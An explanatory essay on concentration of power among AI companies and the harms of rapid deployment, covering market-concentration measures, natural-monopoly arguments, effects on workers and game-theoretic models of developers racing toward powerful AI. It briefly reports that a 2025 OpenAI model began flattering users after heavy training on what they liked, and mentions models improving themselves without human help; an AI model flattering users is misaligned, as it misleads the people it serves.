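# Concentration of power in AI companies and the harms of rapid deployment

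## What concentration of power and rapid deployment mean in AI

Concentration of power in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a few companies control the most capable AI models and much of the computing equipment and data used to build them. Rapid deployment means that companies release those models to very large numbers of people soon after building them, before users, schools, employers and regulators have time to adjust. Researchers and officials often discuss the two together because each may increase the other. A company that expects the leader to become dominant has a reason to release early, and an early release may attract the users who make the company dominant.

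An AI model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text, images or other data to produce things like answers, software and pictures. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. Few organisations can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that at least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems in early 2026.

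Observers disagree about how worried to be. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, argues that the firms that came to dominate the internet are now using the same control of computing power, data and distribution to dominate AI. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that the structure of the market is still open and sketches four ways it could develop. Only one has the developers of frontier models collecting the profits that investors expect, but the suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that model prices are falling and the leading model changes often, but that the inputs models depend on are strongly concentrated.

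### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI: chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications. An upstream firm supplies an input to a downstream firm, which sells closer to the final user.

Chips come first, and making them takes several steps, which Akimitsu (2026) traces from start to finish in *Artificial Intelligence*. Nvidia and AMD design the processors, called accelerators, that train and run AI models; Nvidia sells by far the most. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the most advanced accelerators and joins them to their memory, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply that memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. These steps depend in turn on electricity and refined minerals such as gallium, which comes almost entirely from China.

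Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google are the largest, with Amazon first. The ranking still changes. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported that SpaceX and the model developer Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

Data come from the open web, from publishers and other owners who license them, and from paid workers who write and label examples. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor organise this work. Developers can also learn from what users ask a chatbot and how they react to the answers.

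Companies in the model layer use computing power and data to train AI systems. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory DeepMind) and Meta. Others include Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some of these firms keep their models closed and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

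People use AI through applications. These include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, AI features in office software, and many specialised products whose makers pay to use someone else's model.

The AI industry is less orderly than a stack. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and found a network with loops. The same company often plays several roles. OpenAI, for instance, is a research laboratory, supplies models to other firms and operates a chatbot. Money can also move in a circle, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. The map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals, and it is most detailed around the 36 large model developers from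 which the search started.

### Market power and how economists measure concentration

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing most of its customers. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market, an input or a capability. Economists warn against treating concentration as proof of market power, as people often do. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro's argument that a firm may hold a large share simply because it is more efficient than its rivals, so one has to ask why concentration rose in each market.

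The usual yardstick for concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from near 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Take five firms with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650

Squaring market shares gives big firms extra weight. The largest firm here has 40 percent of sales but contributes 60 percent of the index. If the two smallest firms merged, their joint contribution would rise from 200 to 400, raising the index to 2,850.

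US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the index, according to their 2023 merger guidelines. The 2010 guidelines had set the threshold at 2,500. Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is 3.8 for the example and about 5.6 for a market at the 1,800 threshold.

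An HHI depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu gets a low score for frontier models when he counts by company and a very high one when he counts by country, since nearly all the models come from the United States or China. Both scores are valid, but an antitrust lawyer would want the one by company and a foreign ministry the one by country.

The index also describes a single moment, while much of the argument about AI concerns what happens next. This is why there is interest in contestability, which is how easily new or smaller firms can enter a market and take customers from the leaders. Two firms that share a market may still have to behave well if customers can leave easily, but switching costs usually make leaving hard. Brookings gives the example of OpenAI changing the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, which left hundreds of applications built on it facing expensive migrations.

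Vertical integration means that one company operates at several layers of the stack, as Google does with cloud computing, models and applications. It is not harmful in itself and can lower prices. When separate monopolists control successive layers, each adds its own markup, so the final product costs more than if one firm owned the whole chain. Akimitsu traces this result to a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler. The danger is that an integrated firm can also favour its own products. A cloud company that trains models could offer rival developers worse terms or make them wait longer for chips. Shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers is called foreclosure. The OECD describes a newer form, in which a developer reserves its most capable model for selected partners.

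For some inputs, a supplier has far more power over buyers by refusing to sell than by raising the price. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result about costs. When an input's price rises by a small percentage, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of total cost. If gallium makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by only about 1 percent, but a chipmaker that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. Governments can also withhold inputs, as China did when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

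### Three kinds of power

These economic terms describe power over markets. AI companies may also acquire power over governments and law, and power over what users see and believe. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in societies that use AI, divides power more finely into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic power (control over what people take as fact) and narrative power (influence over how they interpret it) both fall under power over what users see and believe.

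A company gains power over government and law by lobbying, funding campaigns, providing expertise that officials lack, or becoming a supplier that a ministry cannot easily replace. At the extreme, this leads to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A company also has power over users through its product. A chatbot's developer decides how it answers contested questions, which sources it draws on, whether it flatters users, and what it declines to discuss, and applies those decisions across millions of conversations.

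A company can have one of these powers without the others. ASML has about as much market power as a company can have, but no say in what chatbots tell people. A chatbot with a tenth of a fiercely competitive market may still shape the opinions of tens of millions of people. So even an accurate low HHI for models doesn't rule out concentrated power over politics or beliefs. One power can also be used to gain another. Akimitsu cites Luigi Zingales, who argued that market power gives a firm both the money to seek political influence and a motive to protect its position, and that this influence then strengthens its hold on the market.

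### Speed of development and speed of deployment

Development is the work of making a model more capable, and deployment is making it available to users. A company can do one quickly and the other slowly, though public argument about whether AI is moving too fast tends to conflate them. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Conversely, a firm that adds an older model to a popular messaging app can reach a huge number of people overnight without any advance in capability. Adoption is separate from both, since people and firms may take years to reorganise their work around a tool that is already on sale.

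The distinction between development and deployment matters for remedies. In a staged release, a company first gives a model to a limited group and widens access as evidence of its safety comes in, which slows deployment but may not affect development. Pacing means deliberately developing or releasing AI more slowly than a company could, so it may apply to either. Some deployments are also hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it, and Bengio and colleagues observe that repairing even a closed model after release disrupts everyone who has built on it.

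Speed also makes it hard for lawmakers to decide when to act, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Models improve from month to month, major legislation takes years, and solid evidence of harm arrives late. Governments may entrench a rule that does not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait.

### The chain that links the two worries

The argument for treating concentration of power and rapid deployment as one problem depends on four linked claims, each of which could be false or true only under certain conditions.

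1. **Being ahead is worth a great deal.** If the leading developer can expect lasting profits and influence, it has much to lose by coming second. The OECD lists reasons to think so, including economies of scale and first-mover advantages. Against this, it also finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. If models become interchangeable, as in two of Gahntz's scenarios, a lead buys little.

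2. **The size of the prize pushes companies to release early.** Bengio and colleagues reason that a firm that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a formal model from 2016 in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgments of 272 experts, one respondent expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable. That is a forecast of what firms will do, and no substitute for evidence of what they did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic scenarios, cautions that competition does not invariably reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in each setting. A firm that fears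 for its reputation might test more because rivals are waiting for it to stumble.

3. **Early release harms people.** Laboratory tests miss some faults that appear only in use, and part of the damage falls on people who never chose the product, such as the victims of fake intimate images. A developer that does not bear those costs has less reason to prevent them. The difficulty is to show that haste was the cause. A flaw that another three months of testing would not have found is an argument about the technology, and says little about the speed of its release. Delay has a price as well, which falls on those whom the model would have helped.

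4. **Users make the leader stronger.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes the loop in its simplest form: more data make better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. Revenue and habit could have the same effect without any help from data. How much today's models really gain from their users' conversations is an empirical matter, and so is how readily those users leave.

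If the fourth claim holds, it raises the stakes in the first, and the chain of claims becomes a loop. But either worry can hold without that loop. A monopolist with no close rivals could release slowly and still dictate prices and pressure legislators, while many small developers could be reckless without any of them becoming powerful. The two worries may even call for opposite remedies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. On that view, some concentration makes AI safer, and breaking up the leaders would increase competition but also speed up the race.

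Concentration can also increase the danger of a hasty release more directly. Bengio and colleagues warn that when hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, one fault can affect all of them at once.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

No single method can test the whole chain. A theorist can use a formal model to show that a result follows from stated assumptions, for example that rivals who each prefer caution will race anyway, but not that real companies meet those assumptions. Market measurements describe an industry on a given date, but a rise in a firm's share could come from a better product or from foreclosure, which means blocking rivals' access to suppliers or customers.

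Company filings, lobbying disclosures and internal documents come closest to showing what firms did and why. But they are selective, because companies write many of them for investors or regulators, and the most revealing ones tend to become public only through court cases.

Experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect, because researchers who randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without can attribute later differences between the groups to the chatbot. But most such studies are short, and results from a few weeks with volunteers may not predict the effects of years of ordinary use. Usage data and surveys cover far more people over longer periods, but they don't show whether AI caused the changes they record. A well-documented case proves that a harm can happen, which is sometimes all a regulator needs to know. Estimating how often it happens also requires a count of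 the releases that went well, which hardly anyone keeps.

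## Economic theory on whether a few firms will control AI

Economists who expect a few firms to control AI base their argument mainly on its cost structure. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish three of these costs. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data, is a large fixed cost that a company pays once, however many customers it wins. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use and costs much less. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests, adds only a small cost per request.

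### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Suppose a company spends $5 billion to develop a model and $1 to serve each unit, say a month of use by one customer. Its average cost per unit is:

average cost = $5 billion ÷ number of units + $1

The average cost per unit is $6 at one billion units and $2 at five billion. The larger firm can charge $4, earn a profit of $10 billion and still undercut a smaller rival that needs $6 to break even. It can do this with an identical model and no unfair tactics.

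A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. With C for total cost and Q₁ and Q₂ for the output of two firms, the condition is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In the example, one firm can supply six billion units for $11 billion. Two firms together would need $16 billion, because each has to develop its own model. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has this structure. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes their argument and rejects it.

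Competition in such a market is unstable. If two firms sell identical models, each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $1, the cost of serving one more unit. At that price, neither recovers its $5 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought AI prices in late 2024 were close to it. Eventually one firm has to leave, unless the two can make their products different enough that customers stop switching for a slightly lower price.

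The number of firms that can survive depends on the size of the market relative to the fixed cost of a model. Say customers buy 10 billion units at $3 each, and the industry earns $20 billion over its serving costs. That covers four models at $5 billion each. If the next generation costs $15 billion per model and demand stays the same, industry earnings cover only one. If demand also triples, they cover four again. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled each year, which pushes the industry toward monopoly. But the market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether it or the spending will grow faster.

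Economies of scope add to the advantage of size. One model can write software, edit text and give health advice, so its developer can spread the fixed cost over many industries. A company that built a model only for hospitals would have to recover a similar sum from hospitals alone, so it would probably do better to rent a general model and fine-tune it on medical records. Economies of scope therefore favour concentration among companies that build models more than among those that apply them. Korinek and Vipra expect the records that ordinary companies already hold to become valuable for fine-tuning.

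### Feedback from users, and from AI itself

Social networks tend toward monopoly because each new member makes the network more useful to the others. Chatbots mostly lack this effect, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. They do have a data loop, in which data from users improves the model and a better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this loop exists but don't regard user data as the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a data loop can favour the firm that is behind. If the ten-millionth conversation improves a model much less than the ten-thousandth did, a small firm improves its model more with each new user than the leader does.

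Goldstein and Salib go further and treat user data as nearly irrelevant. Developers now improve their best models mainly through reinforcement learning. They have a model attempt hard problems with checkable answers many times, then adjust it to make the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. The scarce inputs are therefore well-designed problems and practice environments, which engineers can build without a large customer base. More user data may even do harm. In 2025 OpenAI found that one of its models had begun to flatter people, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to too much training on what users liked. They concede that real use could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. The same might be true of office work whose quality no program can check.

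Switching costs can protect a leader even if the data loop is weak. A customer who would lose $100 worth of time and effort by moving will stay until a rival's offer is at least $100 better. A firm can therefore sell below cost to win customers, then raise its price by up to the switching cost. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for several chatbots. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a plain-language summary of their paper, also cites the effort of learning a new system.

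Goldstein and Salib reply that customers want different things. One person prefers the manner of Anthropic's Claude, another finds ChatGPT better at mathematics, and some will pay for both. These differences make a monopoly less likely, but they also give each firm some market power over the customers who prefer its product.

Korinek and Vipra also describe an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model faster. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the lead widens with each round. At the extreme, a model that could improve itself without human help would give its owner a large monopoly. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss this loop, though it would weaken their argument more than any other mechanism, because their argument depends on followers staying close behind the leader.

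### Integration with chips, clouds and applications

A company can also gain control of the model market through its position in another market, such as cloud computing. A cloud provider that trains its own models might deny or limit a rival developer's access to its servers, but it would then lose the rival's payments. Doing so is worthwhile only if its models gain more than its cloud business loses, which is more likely when customers have few other models to choose from and the rival has few other cloud providers. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and so had the means to harm a company it had invested in.

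Control of data can also give large firms an advantage. Google, Meta and xAI train on material from their own platforms, while large technology companies restrict the programs that rivals use to collect such material. Model developers can also favour some applications over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that whoever controls the infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build the applications.

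Integration has benefits beyond removing the double markup. A chip designer that tailors a processor to one laboratory's models risks having the laboratory demand a lower price once the designer has spent the money. Common ownership removes that risk. Integration can also bring a new competitor into a concentrated market. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Google, whose in-house chips compete with Nvidia's. They otherwise leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and they agree that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. So even if they are right about models, power could remain concentrated in chips and cloud computing.

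### How a price war could end with a few survivors

Korinek and Vipra fear that these forces will together cause market tipping, a shift from many competitors to one or a few dominant firms. They base this pattern on the digital platforms of the early 2000s. A first mover showed that a market existed, and rivals rushed in. All of them lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. When the losses became unsustainable, most failed or were acquired, and the remaining firms began to earn monopoly profits.

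Fierce competition is therefore part of the theory, and today's falling prices don't refute it, which also makes the theory hard to test. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, which warned that the market for the most advanced models might become extremely concentrated. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described a fiercely competitive market in which tipping was a risk. They were right to revise their account. But the same mechanisms are consistent with both a concentrated market and a competitive one, so we can't predict from the mechanisms alone which will last.

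A financial crash could cause weaker AI companies to fail or be bought sooner. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A laboratory that depends on investors to cover its losses cannot survive long once they stop paying, while a company with income from advertising or cloud computing can wait and then take over the laboratory's staff and equipment cheaply. Similar consolidation has happened without a crash. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million in a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the growing investment needed to compete played a large part in this and similar deals.

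The largest firms may be less financially secure than this argument assumes. West (2026) told a US Senate committee that big technology companies had long paid for most AI infrastructure from their revenues, but that the industry increasingly relies on complex and opaque finance. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, expects a crash to unravel the circular deals through which AI companies fund one another, and nobody knows who would be left with the losses. After a crash, newcomers could use cheap data centres and hire unemployed engineers, unless the surviving firms bought or hired them first.

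### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that answering OpenAI's users cost perhaps $5 billion, compared with revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, the fixed cost of training is too small to keep competitors out of the market.

The comparison leaves out most of what a laboratory spends. Goldstein and Salib write that frontier companies are putting all of their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. They treat this as investment in growth. But if a company must keep spending at that rate to stay at the frontier, the spending is a fixed cost that recurs with each generation of models.

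Their argument from fast following is stronger. A follower can build a nearly equal model some months after the leader for far less money. First, better methods keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this cost halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $5 billion would cost $625 million to match two years later. The small firm in the example, with one billion units, would then have an average cost of about $1.63 instead of $6. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, so a firm that uses much less of it ends up only somewhat behind. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 far outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Both figures exclude earlier research.

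Fast following limits a leader's power only if customers will accept the second-best model. A lawyer drafting routine letters can use last year's model, but a bank may need the newest one to defend its software against attackers who have it. Goldstein and Salib accept a general version of this point, that the leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no freely available model can do. They leave open how much of the market those tasks make up. Followers also need to learn the leaders' methods, and Korinek and Vipra note that laboratories have published less since ChatGPT appeared.

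Goldstein and Salib then argue that a little market power may be good. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on innovation. A firm has little reason to improve its product if it has no competitors, and no way to profit from improving it if rivals copy every advance at once. Innovation should be fastest in between, where the leader earns extra profit for a while before losing it to imitators. On this view, about four frontier developers with cheaper followers close behind them might be near the best arrangement. Rules that squeezed the leaders' profits could raise prices and lower quality in the long run.

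This reasoning counts faster innovation as a gain. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to those who want AI to slow down for safety, but they treat that as a separate question. The two questions are hard to separate here, because a temporary profit for whoever is first rewards early release as well as invention.

AI companies would still be powerful in a competitive market. Goldstein and Salib sketch one scenario for 2045 in which the four leading AI firms each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, in a world economy of $672 trillion. Competition holds their margins to about 1 percent, so each makes $100 billion in profit, roughly what Apple or Google can earn today. The firms have no market power in the economist's sense, but Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful.

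### Which assumptions produce which market

Much of this disagreement is about how interchangeable models will become and how much capital a company will need to build a competitive one. Gahntz uses these two questions to build his scenarios.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | High capital barrier? | Who gains, besides suppliers of chips and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Makers and distributors of applications |
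| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Application makers, though most value goes to infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | No | Firms with proprietary data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | Yes | Frontier developers and large technology companies |

Tipping, as Korinek and Vipra describe it, leads to Big AI. Fast following leads to Generic AI, where models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. Goldstein and Salib's other arguments fit different scenarios. If customers' tastes differ enough to keep several firms in business, models are not interchangeable, and the result is closer to Specialized Frontiers. Goldstein and Salib's picture of 2045, in which four giant firms earn thin margins, looks like Brent Crude AI, which Gahntz named after a grade of crude oil.

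Brent Crude AI also looks like the least stable of the four. When products are identical and fixed costs are high, price competition stops firms from recovering their investment. Oil companies avoid this partly because each can pump only so much, so the price can stay above the cost of the next barrel. AI companies would need a similar limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Without one, this scenario could turn into the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra fear.

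### What market power would do to workers

If a few firms gained lasting control of AI, it would affect every industry that buys the technology. Tucker takes a relaxed view in *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI*. She treats AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, and lower costs usually make competition easier. (She discloses that she has consulted for many technology companies.) But the benefit depends on how much of the saving the AI supplier keeps.

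Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports its AI from a foreign monopolist. Some of its firms adopt AI and dismiss workers, who look for jobs in the rest of the economy. Each additional worker there adds less output than the last, so their wages fall. Cheaper goods from the firms that use AI could make up for some of this loss, but the monopolist charges enough to keep those goods expensive, and its profits go abroad. Displaced workers may lose real income when AI arrives at a low price and lose more when its price rises, a result Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm."

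The monopolist can charge in two ways. A usage fee for each unit of AI raises the cost of what a firm produces. An access fee, which a firm pays to use AI at all, discourages new firms from starting. In the model, if each firm's fixed costs double and total spending in the industry stays the same, the number of firms halves. Wages limit the usage fee, because a firm that finds AI too expensive can hire people instead. If a government capped only one of the fees, the monopolist would raise the other.

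Double harm is not the usual outcome. In most models a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces, since employers then buy fewer machines. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reason along these lines that an AI company concerned about the stability of the labour market should, in the short run, charge even more than the price that maximises its profit. (Restrepo sits on an advisory council of Anthropic.) Athey and Scott Morton show what has to be different in a simple version of their model, with two sectors that both sell at fixed world prices. Sector A uses only labour, and sector B also uses AI. If w is the wage of unskilled workers and p is the price of AI, then:

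sign of dw/dp = sign of (R_B − R_A)

R is a sector's spending on skilled workers divided by its spending on unskilled workers. When B relies more on skilled workers than A does, R_B is larger than R_A, and a higher price for AI raises the unskilled wage by moving activity into A. Double harm requires AI to become so cheap that it replaces skilled workers in B as well, until B again relies more on unskilled labour than A does. A price rise then shrinks B, the sector unskilled workers depend on, when their wages may already be lower than before AI arrived.

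The argument applies best to countries that buy AI but don't build it. It is weaker for the United States, where many of the AI companies' shareholders live, although Athey and Scott Morton think it may also roughly describe a country where few people share in AI profits. The outcome also depends heavily on how productive displaced workers can be in their new jobs, which governments can influence.

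### Predictions that evidence could test

Under the natural-monopoly argument, the number of independent frontier developers will fall if the cost of staying at the frontier keeps growing faster than revenue. Researchers can get both figures from company accounts, provided that they count all recurring development costs and not only the final training run. If fast following works, cheaper models will keep matching the leaders within months, and the leaders' higher prices will not last. If the intelligence feedback loop holds, the gap between leaders and followers will instead widen with each generation. Tests of publicly available models can measure that gap, but not a lead that a laboratory keeps for internal use.

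Lock-in is harder to observe. Messer (2026) reports in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the share of enterprises using three or more families of models has risen from 68 to 81 percent, which is evidence against dependence on a single supplier. But a company may use three models for three different jobs and find each one hard to replace, so a better test of lock-in is how many customers leave after a supplier raises its price.

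Prices alone cannot show whether the market will tip toward a few firms, because both sides expect a price war. A bust would be better evidence, because the two sides predict different outcomes. If Wheeler is right, the largest technology companies will absorb failing developers, but if barriers to entry are low, new competitors should enter once funding returns. China may offer an early test. Baker reports that the country's index of AI and technology shares has fallen by 40 percent, even as Chinese models gained a larger share of the world market.

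Economists could test for foreclosure by comparing the terms a cloud company gives its own laboratory with those it offers rivals, but most of the contracts are private. Double harm will take the longest to test because they would need to follow the wages of displaced workers in an importing country through a lasting rise in the price of AI, and so far the price of a given level of capability has been falling.

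## Models of racing developers and of how fast to release

If being first brings lasting profits, a developer may do less safety work to save time. Game theorists study this with models in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Other economists set the race aside and ask how quickly society should adopt a technology whose harms it can't yet foresee.

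### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The variable e measures hostility, from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

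Suppose two fully hostile teams (e = 1) compete with µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.25, half what it expected under complete safety, and the chance of disaster is one in two. If one team cut further to 0.4, its expected payoff would fall to about 0.24, because the added risk outweighs the better chance of winning.

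For n teams that know no capabilities, the general result is:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Risk falls if there are fewer teams or less hostility. It also falls if µ is larger, which means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Disaster is more likely when teams know how capable they are. Suppose each team knows both teams' capabilities and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it with a level just below 0.2 and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by giving up all precautions. Averaged over every possible lead, the chance of disaster is two-thirds. The chance is also two-thirds if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes few precautions.

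The table gives the probability of disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With more teams, the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

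### Models in which developers can slow down

The teams in the 2013 model choose once, whereas real developers watch one another for years and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Neither firm goes past a certain point if each sees immediately when the other stops and the risk of advancing eventually outweighs the gain. This is because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

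Information therefore makes this race safer, whereas in the 2013 model it made the race more dangerous, because a team that knew its rival's strength could work out how much safety it had to give up to win. Here, a firm that knows its rival has stopped can stop too. If each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, both race until disaster. But at moderate levels of trust, detecting a stop somewhat faster can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

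In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists let firms speed up or slow down at any time. They add a safety threshold, which rises steadily as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable AI. Disaster is possible only while the leading model is above the threshold, and firms that pace themselves advance no faster than it does. Whether they will do so depends on the disaster rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, compared with two cutoffs:

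lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible because each firm gains by racing. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either restraint or racing can last, because both firms would be better off pacing themselves but each will race if it expects the other to.

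If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because a firm gives up less by waiting for it. Secrecy can make restraint harder. When rivals see a model only after its release, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a longer lead before they respond.

Other recent models are bleaker. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers race however large the catastrophe might be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They find that with enough competitors, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, reports Dziuda's explanation that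 a firm that stayed out would suffer the disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. Much depends on whether one firm's restraint leads others to slow down. If it doesn't, a cautious firm gives up its chance of winning and gains little safety.

### Fewer developers, more power for each

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, more competitors push each firm from safety toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Giving each firm more computing power always speeds up the race, but when there are few competitors, the firms may also use it to make AI safer. So a government might do better to limit the number of developers than to ration their computing power.

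Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but this would also concentrate power. If two of four equal-sized firms merged, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to 3,750, and customers and governments would have fewer alternatives. Disaster is the only harm in the 2013 model, so a monopoly that builds AI safely counts as a complete success, whatever it then charges or demands. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, warns that a provider that became too big to fail could weaken the government's ability to protect national security. It also warns that a more dispersed market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and coordinate on safety.

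Cooperation between separate companies might achieve some of the safety of a merger without creating a single owner. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, shared accident reports, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. In 2026, rival companies tried to arrange a joint slowdown. However, an agreement to limit what each firm develops can look like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

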